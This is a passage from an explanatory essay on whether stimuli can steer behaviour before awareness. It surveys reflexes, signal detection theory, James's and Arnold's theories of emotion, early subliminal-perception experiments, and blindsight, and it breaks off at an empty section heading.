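# Can a stimulus steer behaviour before it reaches awareness? Blindsight, the Zajonc–Lazarus dispute and judging consciousness from behaviour

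## What it means for a stimulus to guide action before awareness

Psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a stimulus, such as a sight or a touch, can change what people do or feel before they become aware of it, or even if they never do. For example, when someone touches a hot plate, their hand jerks away a moment before they feel pain.

A hand can jerk away from a burn before the pain is felt, because the pain signal takes time to reach the brain. *The Fine Tuning of Pain Thresholds* (Plaghki, Decruynaere and colleagues, 2010) splits the reaction to heat into stages: the skin warms, nerve endings turn the heat into impulses, the impulses travel to the spinal cord, the nervous system selects a response, and the muscles carry it out. Two sets of fibres carry the pain signal, at mean speeds of about 13 and 0.8 metres per second. Over a metre of nerve,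 the fast fibres take roughly 80 milliseconds and the slow ones more than a second, so a single burn can cause two pains, one after the other. The jerk is a reflex that runs through the spinal cord, so the muscles can start to move while the signal is still on its way up to the brain.

The reflex also works when, presumably, nothing hurts. Heat makes both anaesthetised and awake animals pull a limb away, according to the review *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*. But a fast reflex doesn't show that pain is absent. Researchers who record the reflex in people have usually excluded muscle responses that start earlier than about 90 milliseconds after the stimulus, on the view that touch rather than pain drives them. The recordings in *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* include many of these early responses, and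 people found the stimuli that triggered them just as painful as those that triggered later ones.

The hot plate illustrates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a response can come *before* the experience. To test this, a researcher has to time both, which requires that an experience occur. The second is that a response can come *without* any experience. Timing can't establish this, so the researcher has to show that the experience never occurred, which is hard to do.

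People often also claim in these discussions that an affective reaction, such as liking or fear, can occur without recognition of its object. The psychologist Robert Zajonc defended a version of this claim in 1980, and Richard Lazarus disputed it. The claim need not be about awareness. Someone can hear every note of a tune on the radio and plainly enjoy it without knowing whether she has heard it before.

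Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. The burnt hand moves before the person feels pain, whereas the anaesthetised rat shows a reflex and never feels anything. Finding that people like shapes they fail to recognise does not show that they were unaware of the shapes. Even if a person liked something they never consciously saw, they might have recognised it unconsciously before liking it.

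### Terms and measures

Being aware of a stimulus means having a conscious experience of it. *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations by 32 researchers, uses "awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably. Awareness in this sense differs from being awake. Dienes and Seth point out in *Consciousness* that someone who is wide awake may be unaware of a word that flashes past, and a sleeper may be having vivid experiences in a dream. Anaesthesia is meant to remove experience altogether, whereas most experiments in this field involve alert people who seem to miss one particular thing.

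Affect is a positive or negative reaction to something, whether or not the person consciously feels it. Cognition is the processing of information about a stimulus. In the narrow sense, it means recognising or categorising the stimulus, while in the broad sense it covers any processing of what the stimulus means. The difference matters for the claim about liking and recognition because a reaction that needs no cognition in the narrow sense may still need some in the broad sense.

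Experiments on unconscious processing usually combine two kinds of measure. A direct measure is a question about the stimulus, meant to find out whether the person was aware of it. An indirect measure is an effect of the stimulus on something else, such as reaction time, liking or brain activity. The standard set-up uses masking, which makes a brief stimulus invisible by showing another just before or after it. In one common version, a digit (the "prime") flashes up and a mask hides it, then a second digit (the "target") appears in plain view. The participant says whether the target is larger or smaller than five. If she answers faster when the prime was on the same side of five as the target, the prime has had an effect, and her speed is the indirect measure. For the direct measure, the experimenter asks her about the prime.

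To test whether participants were aware of a hidden digit, Stockart and colleagues recommend asking whether it was larger or smaller than five, since this is the feature that is supposed to influence behaviour. If the experimenter asks for the exact digit instead, a participant who caught a glimpse of it may answer wrongly, and her results will then be mistaken for unconscious processing.

*Debate on Unconscious Perception* (Phillips and Block, 2016) describes an experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge (2014) that gives an idea of the size of such effects. People identified the colour of a mask about 25 milliseconds faster when a hidden prime had the same surface colour. The advantage remained even when they could not detect the prime at all.

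Direct measures can be subjective or objective. In a subjective measure, people report whether they saw anything and how clearly. In an objective measure, they answer a question about the stimulus, usually as a forced choice in which they must pick an answer even if they feel they are guessing. People say they see nothing when a stimulus is below the *subjective threshold*, and their forced choices fall to chance when it is below the *objective threshold*.

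Between the objective and subjective thresholds, people say they see nothing but still choose correctly more often than chance. The best-known example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's primary visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes two research traditions that interpret this pattern in opposite ways. Researchers who rely on the objective threshold take any above-chance choosing as a sign of awareness, while those who rely on the subjective threshold take it as evidence of unconscious perception when the person sincerely reports seeing nothing. The paper also reviews studies in which the two thresholds coincide and others in which the subjective one comes first, so neither group can assume that the gap is always there.

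### Experience and report

All direct measures rely on people's answers, so they reveal what people experience only to the extent that people can report it. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block argued that the word "consciousness" is used for two different things. A state is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and *access* conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for guiding action and for report. These are at least different concepts, and Block has also argued that the first can occur without the second.

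One of Block's arguments starts from very brief visual memory. A viewer who sees a grid of letters for an instant may have the impression of having seen all of them, yet manage to name only a few before the rest fade. He concludes that she experienced more than she could report. Another of his arguments is that activity looping within the visual areas at the back of the brain might be enough for experience, even if it never reaches the frontal areas that reasoning and report depend on.

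Critics reply that nobody can distinguish experience without access from unconscious processing. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose to treat the two types as necessary conditions for consciousness. On their account, processing is conscious only if the information is in a form that could be experienced and other systems in the brain have access to it. The philosopher Ian Phillips objected in a reply, *In defense of a distinction* (2026), that this settles Block's question by definition. Whether experience without access ever happens is partly an empirical question, and a new definition cannot rule it out. The objection seems right, though it gives no reason to think that such experiences exist.

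Stockart and colleagues take no side. They count a stimulus as consciously perceived if the person could report having perceived it when asked, which is a sensible rule for a laboratory. But if Block is right, some of what they count as unconscious is experience that people cannot report. That would weaken evidence for responses *without* experience. It would also complicate evidence for responses *before* experience, since a person might begin to experience a stimulus before being able to report it.

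### Signal detection theory

Reports also pose a more ordinary problem, whether or not Block is right, because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say they saw something. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s, separates how well people can tell stimuli apart from how willing they are to say "yes".

Suppose a woman watches a screen for 200 trials. A faint patch appears on 100 of them, and the screen stays blank on the rest. After each trial she says "seen" or "not seen". Signal detection theory assumes that every trial, even a blank one, produces some evidence in her visual system, and that the amount varies because nerve cells are noisy and attention wanders. The strength of the evidence on blank trials follows a bell curve, the *noise distribution*. The patch adds to the evidence, so the patch trials follow another bell curve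 further to the right, the *signal distribution*. The two curves overlap, so some blank trials produce stronger evidence than some patch trials.

She cannot tell which curve the evidence on a given trial came from, so she adopts a cut-off, the *criterion*, and says "seen" whenever the evidence exceeds it. A "seen" is a hit if there was a patch and a false alarm if the screen was blank. The hit rate is the share of the signal distribution above her criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the noise distribution above it.

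Her *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1, and z(0.98) is about 2. A d′ of 0 means that patches and blanks produce the same evidence, so she cannot tell them apart.

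Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through the scores of two people in a memory test for faces. The same figures serve for two people looking for a faint patch:

| | "Seen" on 100 stimulus trials (hits) | "Seen" on 100 blank trials (false alarms) | Correct answers out of 200 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 84 | 16 | 168 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Person B | 98 | 50 | 148 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

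Person A and Person B are equally sensitive, but B has a lower, more liberal criterion and so says "seen" 148 times, compared with A's 100. B would seem to see better if we looked only at hits, while A would seem to see better if we counted correct answers.

A criterion that is too high is the case that matters for claims about unconscious perception. Suppose someone with the same d′ of 2 says "seen" only when the evidence is three standard deviations above the centre of the noise distribution. She will report about 16 of the 100 patches and almost never report a patch on a blank screen. In a forced-choice task, a patch appears in one of two intervals and she has to say which. She no longer needs a criterion, because she can pick whichever interval produced the stronger evidence. The difference in evidence between the two intervals averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2, so she will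 be right about 92% of the time. Caution alone explains why she picks the right interval so often yet denies seeing about 84 of every 100 patches.

Phillips and Block mention low confidence, low mood and preconceptions about the experiment's purpose as reasons participants might be cautious, and Dienes and Seth add the wish not to look silly. Finer scales help only up to a point. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that a scale with four ratings involves three criteria, so a participant who chooses between "no experience", "brief glimpse" and two clearer grades still has to decide where each grade begins.

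The formula for d′ assumes that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. If either assumption fails, d′ will shift when the criterion does. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal standard deviations as particularly doubtful, and "yes" and "no" answers alone are not enough to check it.

Signal detection theory does not show that people who deny seeing something were merely being cautious. Phillips (2018), in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered*, thinks caution may well explain many supposed cases of unconscious perception, but he cites the psychologist Neil Macmillan's 1986 point that nothing in the theory settles whether a stimulus whose evidence falls below the criterion is consciously perceived. The person might have a faint experience that they do not think worth reporting, or no experience at all, and the hits and false alarms would be the same.

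How we interpret such results therefore depends partly on our theory of consciousness. Dienes and Seth explain that if a state is conscious only when a person represents herself as being in it, her sincere denial counts strongly against awareness. Her denial counts for much less if looping activity in the visual areas is enough to make the state conscious. In *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a commentary on Stockart and colleagues, Phillips doubts that improved experiments alone can settle which interpretation is right.

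Researchers agree more about stimuli below the objective threshold. Dienes and Seth note that, under all the main theories they compare, a researcher could infer a lack of awareness when forced choices are at chance. In practice, though, showing that d′ is zero and not just small takes a great many trials. Stockart and colleagues also warn that researchers who weaken a stimulus enough to be sure it is below the threshold may leave it too weak to have a measurable effect.

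## James's bear and the first experiments on unnoticed stimuli, 1884 to 1960

Someone who touches a hot plate moves their hand before they feel pain. In 1884 the American psychologist William James argued that fear works similarly, with the body reacting first and the person feeling afraid as a result. People still use his example of running from a bear when they discuss whether action can come before feeling or thought. That same year, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow presented one of the first attempts to measure the effect of unnoticed stimuli.

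### James's theory of emotion

James argued in *What is an Emotion?* that when we see a bear, our body reacts, and our feeling of that reaction is the fear. According to common sense, the fear comes first and makes us run. He limited the theory to emotions with an obvious bodily expression, such as fear, anger and rapture, and set aside milder ones like the pleasure of solving a problem. The Danish physician Carl Lange independently published much the same theory, so psychologists call it the James–Lange theory.

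James's main argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine being terrified, then take away the racing heart, the shallow breathing, the trembling lips, the weak legs and the gooseflesh. James thought that nothing would remain except a cold judgement that it would be best to run. He admitted that some people who tried this disagreed with him, and that many could not understand the question. But even if he was right, it would show only that bodily feelings are an essential part of fear. Fear might still begin at the sight of the bear, with the bodily feelings following a moment later.

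James used everyday cases to show that the body reacts first. When we suddenly see a dark moving form in the woods, he wrote, our heart stops and we catch our breath before we have any clear idea of danger. At seven or eight, he fainted while stirring a bucket of horse's blood, although he had felt only curiosity and had never heard that blood could make people faint.

In all these cases, James put the bodily reaction before the felt emotion but after the sight of the object. In his account of the brain, the cortex registers the object, nerve currents run down to the muscles, skin and internal organs, and the cortex then registers the changes there. The person feels an emotion about the object only after this last step. So the bear example does not show that anyone can act on a stimulus before becoming aware of it.

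The dark form in the woods fits a different claim, that the body can react before a person identifies what they see. A walker may be fully aware of a dark shape without knowing whether it is a bear or a bush. Zajonc later made a similar point with a rabbit that meets a snake.

James reported no timings for any of this. He believed that people feel every bodily change the moment it occurs, so on his theory the fear might begin almost as soon as the reaction does.

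### The caged bear and the umbrella

James replied to his critics in *The Physical Basis of Emotion* (1894). One of them, W. L. Worcester, had pointed out that a caged bear may arouse only curiosity, and that a well-armed hunter might be pleased to meet a loose one. He concluded that people run from a bear if they think it could hurt them, not merely because they see it. Worcester also imagined a man who sees a shower coming and runs for shelter. He argued that, by James's reasoning, the man is afraid of getting wet because he runs, and that if he steps into a shop and buys an umbrella instead, his fear must consist in buying it.

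James blamed the umbrella problem on his own brevity. He had meant "run" to stand for many bodily changes, the most important of which were in the internal organs. Someone who wants to stay dry may have hardly any of these changes. Expecting wet skin or spoiled clothes is a much milder state than fearing a bear, and his deliberate actions are not part of the feeling. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test because an onlooker cannot see changes in the internal organs as he can see running.

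James conceded more in his answer about the caged bear. With experience, he wrote, people come to react to the whole situation rather than to the object alone. The same bear can make us flee or attack, depending on whether it gives us the idea of its killing us or of our killing it. He insisted that the real question was whether the emotion follows that idea directly or through the body's reaction. This is consistent with his theory of what fear is, but the example no longer suggests that the body reacts before thought, because an experienced adult grasps what the bear means first.

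James had written in 1884 that his theory would be false if someone who had lost all bodily sensation still felt strong emotions. He knew of a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had no sensation except in one eye and one ear. The boy showed shame when he soiled his bed, and grief when he could no longer taste a favourite dish. His doctor, Professor Strümpell, added that the boy often quarrelled with the hospital attendants and seemed afraid of punishment. James replied that Strümpell had observed only the outward signs of emotion and had not asked the boy what he felt. A stranger who watched the boy eat would also assume he was hungry, until the boy explained that he felt no hunger.

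By 1894 James had a case that suited his theory better. The French physician Paul Sollier had examined a man of 44 with almost no bodily sensation, who said that nothing interested him and that he neither loved nor disliked anybody. Only a visit from his wife moved him a little, and he described the feeling as a stroke in the stomach. Sollier also used hypnosis to remove sensation in two women. When they lost feeling in their internal organs, their emotions nearly disappeared, but when they lost it only in the outer parts of the body, their emotions were almost normal. James welcomed these results but cautioned that hypnotic suggestion is unreliable, and that damage to the man's nervous system might have caused both the numbness and the apathy.

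### Arnold's theory of appraisal

James left open why the body reacts to a bear. Kappas notes in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…* (2006) that James appealed to a "preorganized mechanism" connecting perceptions to bodily changes, but was not very specific about it. The psychologist Magda Arnold gave a fuller answer in 1960. She argued that an emotion begins with an appraisal, an estimate of whether something is good or bad for oneself.

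One of Arnold's examples was a finger jabbed at the eye. We pull back instantly, even if we know the other person does not mean to touch us. She reasoned that before we move, we must somehow have estimated that the finger could hurt us. Since the movement is immediate and can go against what we know, the estimate must be immediate too. A slower, reflective judgement may follow and correct the first one, which changes the emotion. Kappas stresses that an emotion can occur without the reflective judgement.

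For Arnold, an emotion was a felt tendency to approach or avoid something. Reisenzein, in *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective* (2006), shows that her appraisals covered not only whether the thing is good or bad, but also whether it is already present and how hard it would be to cope with. In her theory, we feel fear when something bad has not yet happened and seems too difficult to deal with. This accounts for Worcester's bears, because the caged one is unlikely to do any harm and the hunter thinks he can cope with the loose one.

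Arnold's two interpreters differ on what must come before the appraisal. According to Reisenzein, a person typically first forms a factual belief, for example that there is a bear ahead, and this sets off the evaluation. Kappas says the immediate appraisal does not at first require recognising the object. Arnold's own wording leaves room for both, since she held that we must perceive or know the object in some way, but need not do so accurately or correctly. Someone could, for example, flinch from something coming at their face without knowing what it is.

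The finger example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reflex that responds to anything growing rapidly in the visual field would protect the eye just as well as an estimate of harm. Arnold assumed that such a quick and useful movement has to rest on an estimate. We could call the reflex an appraisal, but the word would then explain little more than James's mechanism did.

The example also isn't evidence about awareness of the finger. Arnold thought that people do not notice themselves making the appraisal, but they usually see the finger.

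### Peirce and Jastrow's experiment

To find out whether people can respond to something they do not notice, researchers have to present very weak stimuli many times and count the responses. Peirce and Jastrow did this with pressure on a fingertip in *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885). They were testing a view they associated with the German physicist Gustav Fechner, that people cannot tell two stimuli apart unless the stimuli differ by some minimum amount. If that were true, people comparing stimuli with a smaller difference would be right only half the time. Peirce and Jastrow suspected that small accidental disturbances between the skin and the brain add error to every comparison, so that even a tiny difference would make correct answers slightly more common than wrong ones. Signal detection theory later built on much the same idea.

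The two men acted as their own subjects. They converted a post-office scale so that a kilogram in its pan pressed on the finger with a quarter of its weight. An extra 15 grams in the pan therefore added less than 4 grams of pressure. Hidden by a screen, the operator gently added a small weight and then removed it, or did the reverse. He used a shuffled pack of red and black cards to determine the order, so the subject could not guess it. The subject said which order he had felt and rated his confidence from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that he had no preference for either answer and that it seemed nonsensical to answer at all. Each man completed 150 trials in a two-hour sitting. Cristalli and Jackson later rebuilt the device and re-enacted the experiment, as they describe in *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus*.

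Peirce and Jastrow gave the number of errors at each level of confidence, which makes it possible to work out how often they were right when they gave a 0:

| Subject | Extra weights (grams) | All trials | Trials with confidence 0 | Correct on those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce | 15, 30, 60 | 1,125 | 706 | 436 (62%) |
| Jastrow | 15, 30, 60 | 1,975 | 1,123 | 783 (70%) |
| Jastrow | 5, 10, 20 | 1,675 | 1,560 | 1,038 (67%) |

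If they had only been guessing, they would have been right about half the time. Peirce's 436 correct answers are about six standard deviations above that, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Jastrow's figures are a little harder to interpret, because in his later sessions he unconsciously began keeping count of the two orders and answering accordingly, which may have helped him.

It is less clear what Peirce and Jastrow were unaware of. They felt the pressure on every trial but did not always notice the difference. On the zero-confidence trials, they said they had noticed none when they attended as closely as they conveniently could, but they did not say they had no sensation of one. They concluded that people often rely on sensations too faint for them to be properly aware of. They thought this might explain how people sense what is going on in one another's minds, including some supposed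 cases of telepathy.

Jastrow's ratings also shifted over time. He gave a 0 on 57% of trials with the heavier weights and later on 93% with the lighter ones, even though his judgements had become more accurate. Peirce and Jastrow explained that he no longer had the sensation of a 60-gram difference fresh in his memory. In signal detection terms, his criterion had risen. He might have rated the same pressure difference 1 in the earlier series and 0 in the later one, so a 0 does not reliably show that he felt nothing.

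### Dim lines and imaginary bananas

*Discrimination without awareness in a psychophysical task* (Davis, 1961) reviews several similar experiments that other psychologists ran with visual stimuli. In 1900 Knight Dunlap used the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which small "wings" at the ends of a line change how long it looks. He made the wings so dim that experienced observers rarely reported seeing them, and still found a very slight effect on judgements of length. Two attempts to repeat the result, published in 1907 and 1908, failed. Davis notes that the observers in those studies were experienced or had some hint of the purpose, and that a study in 1931 succeeded with people who had none.

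In a 1910 study, C. W. Perky asked 35 people to look at a screen and imagine an object, such as a tomato. Meanwhile, she projected a faint picture of it and slowly made it brighter. Most described the picture, believing it was their own mental image. Some remarked that they had expected to imagine a banana lying flat, but it had appeared upright, as in the picture. Once they knew about the trick, they could easily see pictures of the same brightness. So Perky's participants were probably aware of the pictures but mistaken about where they came from.

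The same doubt applies to two papers by J. G. Miller from 1939 and 1940. His participants believed they were using clairvoyance to guess the designs on a hidden pack of cards, and they tended to choose the design he was dimly projecting onto the screen in front of them. A faint experience that they mistook for a hunch would explain this.

### Lazarus and McCleary's experiment

In 1951 Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary used a measure that did not depend on what people said. Lazarus later built on Arnold's theory and opposed Zajonc's claim that feeling can come before cognition. The two experimenters showed people ten nonsense syllables and paired five of them with electric shocks until seeing those five made people sweat slightly. Sweat changes how well the skin conducts electricity, so electrodes can detect even a small reaction. The experimenters then flashed the syllables too briefly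 for people to read them reliably, recorded the skin response, and asked which syllable had appeared.

Adams (1957), in *Laboratory Studies of Behavior without Awareness*, describes experiments in which people reacted more often to syllables that had been paired with shock than to others, even when they failed to identify the syllable. Lazarus and McCleary called this "subception". If they were right, the body could react to a threatening word that the person had not consciously read.

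The psychologist Charles Eriksen reviewed the field in 1960 and found no convincing evidence that people can respond differently to stimuli too weak for them to tell apart in words. He doubted that skin responses were more sensitive than verbal reports, and thought that researchers had used poor measures of what people could say. Blake (2020) describes the review in *Reflections on Eriksen's seminal essay on discrimination, performance and learning without awareness*.

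The problem with the 1951 result is that naming a syllable is a coarse test, because people might consciously see part of it and still give the wrong name. Suppose a woman makes out one letter during a flash, which narrows the ten syllables down to three, the correct one and two random others. On average, 63% of her candidates are shock syllables if the correct one is among the five that came with shocks, compared with 37% if it isn't. If her skin's reaction reflects how likely a shock syllable seems, it will be stronger in the first case. But she has to give one name, so she picks one of the three and is wrong two times out of three. The letter she consciously saw will therefore make her skin react more strongly to shock syllables than to the others even on the trials where she is wrong, which is the pattern Lazarus and McCleary found.

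A better question was whether the syllable was one of the five that came with shocks. Stockart and colleagues' rule for direct measures would require that question. The woman in this example could answer it correctly 72% of the time by giving the answer that was true of most of her candidates.

The example shows only that partial information could have produced the 1951 result. Eriksen had better evidence about a similar experiment. In 1958 Norman Dixon flashed 12 words that people could not identify, some neutral ("barn") and some emotional ("penis"), and asked them to say the first word that came to mind. They never guessed correctly. A week later, they matched their guesses to a list of the original words more accurately than chance. Dixon concluded that they had perceived the words unconsciously.

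Fuhrer and Eriksen repeated this part of the study in 1960 and got the same result. They also ran control conditions, such as flashing the words upside down. According to Blake, the controls showed that people had probably used visible features such as the number of letters, rather than the words' meanings. So someone can fail to identify a word every time and still see features that guide their response. This doesn't explain Dixon's other finding, that the emotional words produced stronger skin responses than the neutral ones.

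Eriksen accepted that people constantly use cues without being aware of them, for example when they judge depth. Those cues are strong enough for people to detect. He rejected the idea that people also have a special unconscious sensitivity to stimuli too weak to detect.

Results like Peirce and Jastrow's did not persuade Eriksen either. Blake explains that Eriksen took correct choices made with no confidence as another reason to distrust what people report, and preferred to judge awareness by what they could discriminate. The psychologist John Kihlstrom later objected that above-chance discrimination is how researchers detect unconscious perception. If any successful discrimination counts as awareness, unconscious perception is impossible by definition.

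Kihlstrom makes a good objection to Eriksen's treatment of confidence ratings, but it is a weaker defence of the 1951 experiment, because Lazarus and McCleary could have asked people to choose between "shock" and "no shock" after each flash. If those choices had been at chance while skin responses still differed between the syllables, partial conscious information would have been a poor explanation. Jimenez and colleagues credit Eriksen's critique with moving the field towards designs of this kind, in which researchers look for an effect on an indirect measure while the direct measure is at chance.

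## Blindsight: the patients of the 1970s and the dispute over what they experience

In the 1970s, researchers described patients with brain damage who could tell stimuli apart far more often than chance while insisting they saw nothing. By Eriksen's standard, these patients were aware of the stimuli. Most researchers believed the patients instead, and blindsight became the best-known evidence that people can respond to something without experiencing it.

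### The patients

Each side of the brain has a primary visual cortex, or V1, which receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. Someone who loses V1 on the left can no longer see things to the right of where they are looking, whichever eye they use. Doctors map the blind area by flashing small lights in different places and asking the patient to press a button for each one they see.

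In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost asked patients with damage of this kind to look towards flashes in the blind area. The patients said they could not see the flashes, yet the distance they moved their eyes depended slightly on where the flash had been. A year later, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described DB, who had lost V1 on the right side and reported seeing nothing to his left. When they asked him to guess, he could tell an X from an O, and lines of one orientation from lines of another. Weiskrantz called this ability "blindsight".

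DB probably told the X from the O by the direction of its strokes, rather than by unconsciously recognising the letters. Phillips describes later tests that suggest this in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). DB could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or a square from a rectangle unless the rectangle was very long and thin. When the lines in two figures had matching orientations, he performed at chance.

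Researchers have studied the patient GY more than any other. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of V1 on the left side of his brain, and he remembers walking into lamp-posts as a boy. In some experiments he could almost always tell which way a stimulus in his blind area was moving. In 1997 Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc in one of two time intervals and asked him which. When he knew where the disc might appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one position and 97% at another.

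Unlike GY, who could turn his head and use his good side, the patient TN had lost V1 on both sides. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he walked down a corridor and around the obstacles in it without help. This is hard to reconcile with the argument, made by several theorists, that blindsight must be unconscious because patients never act on it unless an experimenter tells them to guess. But the walk gives no record of what TN experienced as he approached each obstacle, so it is weaker evidence about awareness than a long series of trials with a question after each one.

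De Gelder and colleagues had also shown GY emotional faces in his blind area in 1999. He guessed the expressions more often than chance, which researchers call affective blindsight. Despite the name, GY's task was to identify the emotion a face showed, which is cognition in the narrow sense, so the result can't show that people have affective reactions to things they do not recognise. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, cite work that comes closer to showing this, in which pictures of emotional faces and gestures in the blind area changed patients' pupil size and facial muscle activity. Many researchers trace such reactions to a route through the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in fear.

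It is also unclear what GY picked up from the faces. If Phillips is right that patients with blindsight do not see shapes, GY may have responded to a simpler feature that happened to differ between the expressions.

### Monkeys that treated a target as a blank

Human patients might be using the word "see" in an unusual way. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig avoided this problem by testing monkeys after removing V1 on one side. The monkeys could touch the place where a target had appeared in the affected half of the visual field. In a second task, they had learned a separate response for trials with no target. They gave that response when a target appeared in the affected half.

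Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such experiments in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026). The response for a blank lets the animal report that it sees nothing. If it reports this and then finds the same target once that option is gone, it is behaving like a patient who denies seeing a light and then points to it.

The monkey experiments show that the pattern does not depend on language, but the animals may still have experienced the target. A monkey that has learned to treat bright, clear things as targets and everything else as a blank might well treat a faint, strange impression as a blank. In another experiment that Bhatla and colleagues mention, monkeys without V1 on one side also behaved differently when a target appeared in the affected half of the visual field than when nothing appeared.

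### Routes that bypass V1

Signals from the eye can reach the rest of the brain without passing through V1. Most go first to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station in the thalamus, and then to V1. But some fibres run from the LGN directly to V5, an area that specialises in processing visual motion. Other fibres run from the eye to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes.

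Most studies of these routes have involved fewer than ten patients. Willis, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Voxel-Based Lesion–Symptom Mapping Localizes Residual Visual Function in Hemianopia*, compared brain scans from 39 patients. Each patient said in which of two intervals a patch of drifting stripes had appeared in the blind area. Twenty had some remaining vision. The researchers then looked for brain areas where damage was associated with poor scores.

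How much of V1 a patient had lost made no difference. Damage to V5 mattered much more. Only two of the eight patients who had it did well with the stripes, and those of the eight who also took tests with moving dots and with pictures of faces and places were at chance on both. But an intact V5 was not enough, because seven patients with one also performed at chance. Performance was most strongly associated with damage to part of the optic radiation, the bundle of fibres that leaves the LGN for the visual cortex. This part lies close to V5 and overlaps with the direct route from the LGN.

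This helps to explain why some patients can guess correctly and others can't. It does not show whether they experience anything, and Willis and colleagues did not systematically ask. The same kind of connection has also been linked to vision that is plainly conscious. In 1917 the army doctor George Riddoch described soldiers who saw movement in their blind areas but no distinct moving object. Sungkarat, Chaeyklinthes and colleagues (2024), in *Preserved motion perception and the density of cortical projections to V5*, tested 20 patients for this ability by asking them to press a key whenever they perceived movement, without guessing. Patients with a denser connection between the LGN and V5, in this case on the less damaged side of the brain, scored higher. Sungkarat and colleagues complain that other researchers count such patients as having blindsight. They are right to object, because a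 patient who reports movement is no evidence for unconscious vision.

### Phillips's argument

Phillips thinks no patient provides evidence of unconscious perception. He argues that people with blindsight consciously see whatever they can discriminate, but that this vision is so poor and unlike ordinary sight that they use a very strict criterion for reporting it. John Campion, Richard Latto and Y. M. Smith had proposed something similar in 1983, and most researchers considered it refuted.

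The earlier calculation for a cautious observer with a d′ of 2 also applies to a hypothetical case closer to blindsight. Suppose a patient has a d′ of 1.5 in his blind area and says "seen" only when the evidence is at least three standard deviations above the centre of the noise distribution. The signal distribution is centred 1.5 standard deviations above the noise, so his criterion is 1.5 standard deviations above the centre of the signal. About 7% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so he reports about 7% of targets. He also says "seen" on about 0.1% of blanks. A doctor who mapped his vision would conclude that he was blind there.

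In a forced choice between two intervals, the evidence for the correct interval exceeds the evidence for the other by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √2. A difference of zero is 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, standard deviations below that average, so the correct interval has the stronger evidence about 86% of the time.

GY's real figures are not far from this. In 1998 Paul Azzopardi and Cowey found that when he answered "yes" or "no", his criterion was 1.867 from the midpoint between the two distributions, where an unbiased person's criterion would be. In a forced choice he had almost no bias. They commented that this difference could make his scores on the two tasks look very different if his d′ was more than about 1. The second column below shows what follows from GY's criterion and a d′ of exactly 1.

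| | Constructed patient (d′ = 1.5) | GY's criterion with d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Seen" on target trials | 7% | 9% |
| "Seen" on blank trials | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Correct answers, "yes" or "no" | 53% | 54% |
| Correct answers, forced choice | 86% | 76% |

A single source of evidence produces all the numbers in each column, so we need not suppose that the patient has separate conscious and unconscious visual systems. Phillips regards this as a reason to prefer his account unless something contradicts it. But Macmillan's point applies here too: the arithmetic can't settle whether the patient experiences anything when he says "not seen". Phillips therefore looks for other evidence in what patients say when they are asked a different question.

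Stoerig and Erhardt Barth mapped GY's vision twice in 2001 with the same white stimulus. When they told him to press a button if he *saw* something, he responded almost only at the centre of his vision and along the midline. When they told him to press if he was *aware* of something, he also responded across large parts of the blind area. Weiskrantz had reported the same change in another patient, EY, in 1980. GY did not always deny seeing, however. In the 1997 experiment with the black disc, he reported awareness on more than 60% of trials at the two positions where he was nearly always right, and he said he was "seeing a lot".

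If the same conscious signal produces both the guesses and the reports, patients should also guess better when they report more awareness. Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche tested this in 1998 by asking GY for the direction of a moving stimulus in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported no awareness and was at chance, or reported awareness and did better. But in a cluster of blocks, the ones that matter for blindsight, he did significantly better than chance while reporting no awareness. Phillips suggests that GY was bored or tired and had stopped reporting faint impressions, or was trying to give the experimenters what they expected. Either is possible, but the data do not show that either happened.

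Phillips also relies on a patient known as GR, whom Morten Overgaard and colleagues tested in 2008. They flashed letters in her blind area and asked her either to say whether she had seen each one or to rate its clarity on a four-point scale. When she used the scale, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, and Overgaard later wrote that her blindsight seemed to disappear. According to the scores reproduced in Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, she answered "not seen" to the yes-or-no question on 26 of 33 trials and was right on 12 of those 26. On the scale, she chose "not seen" only three times and was wrong each time. So GR had faint experiences that the yes-or-no question missed, which supports Phillips. But three trials are far too few to establish that she could answer correctly only when she experienced something.

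### What patients say they experience

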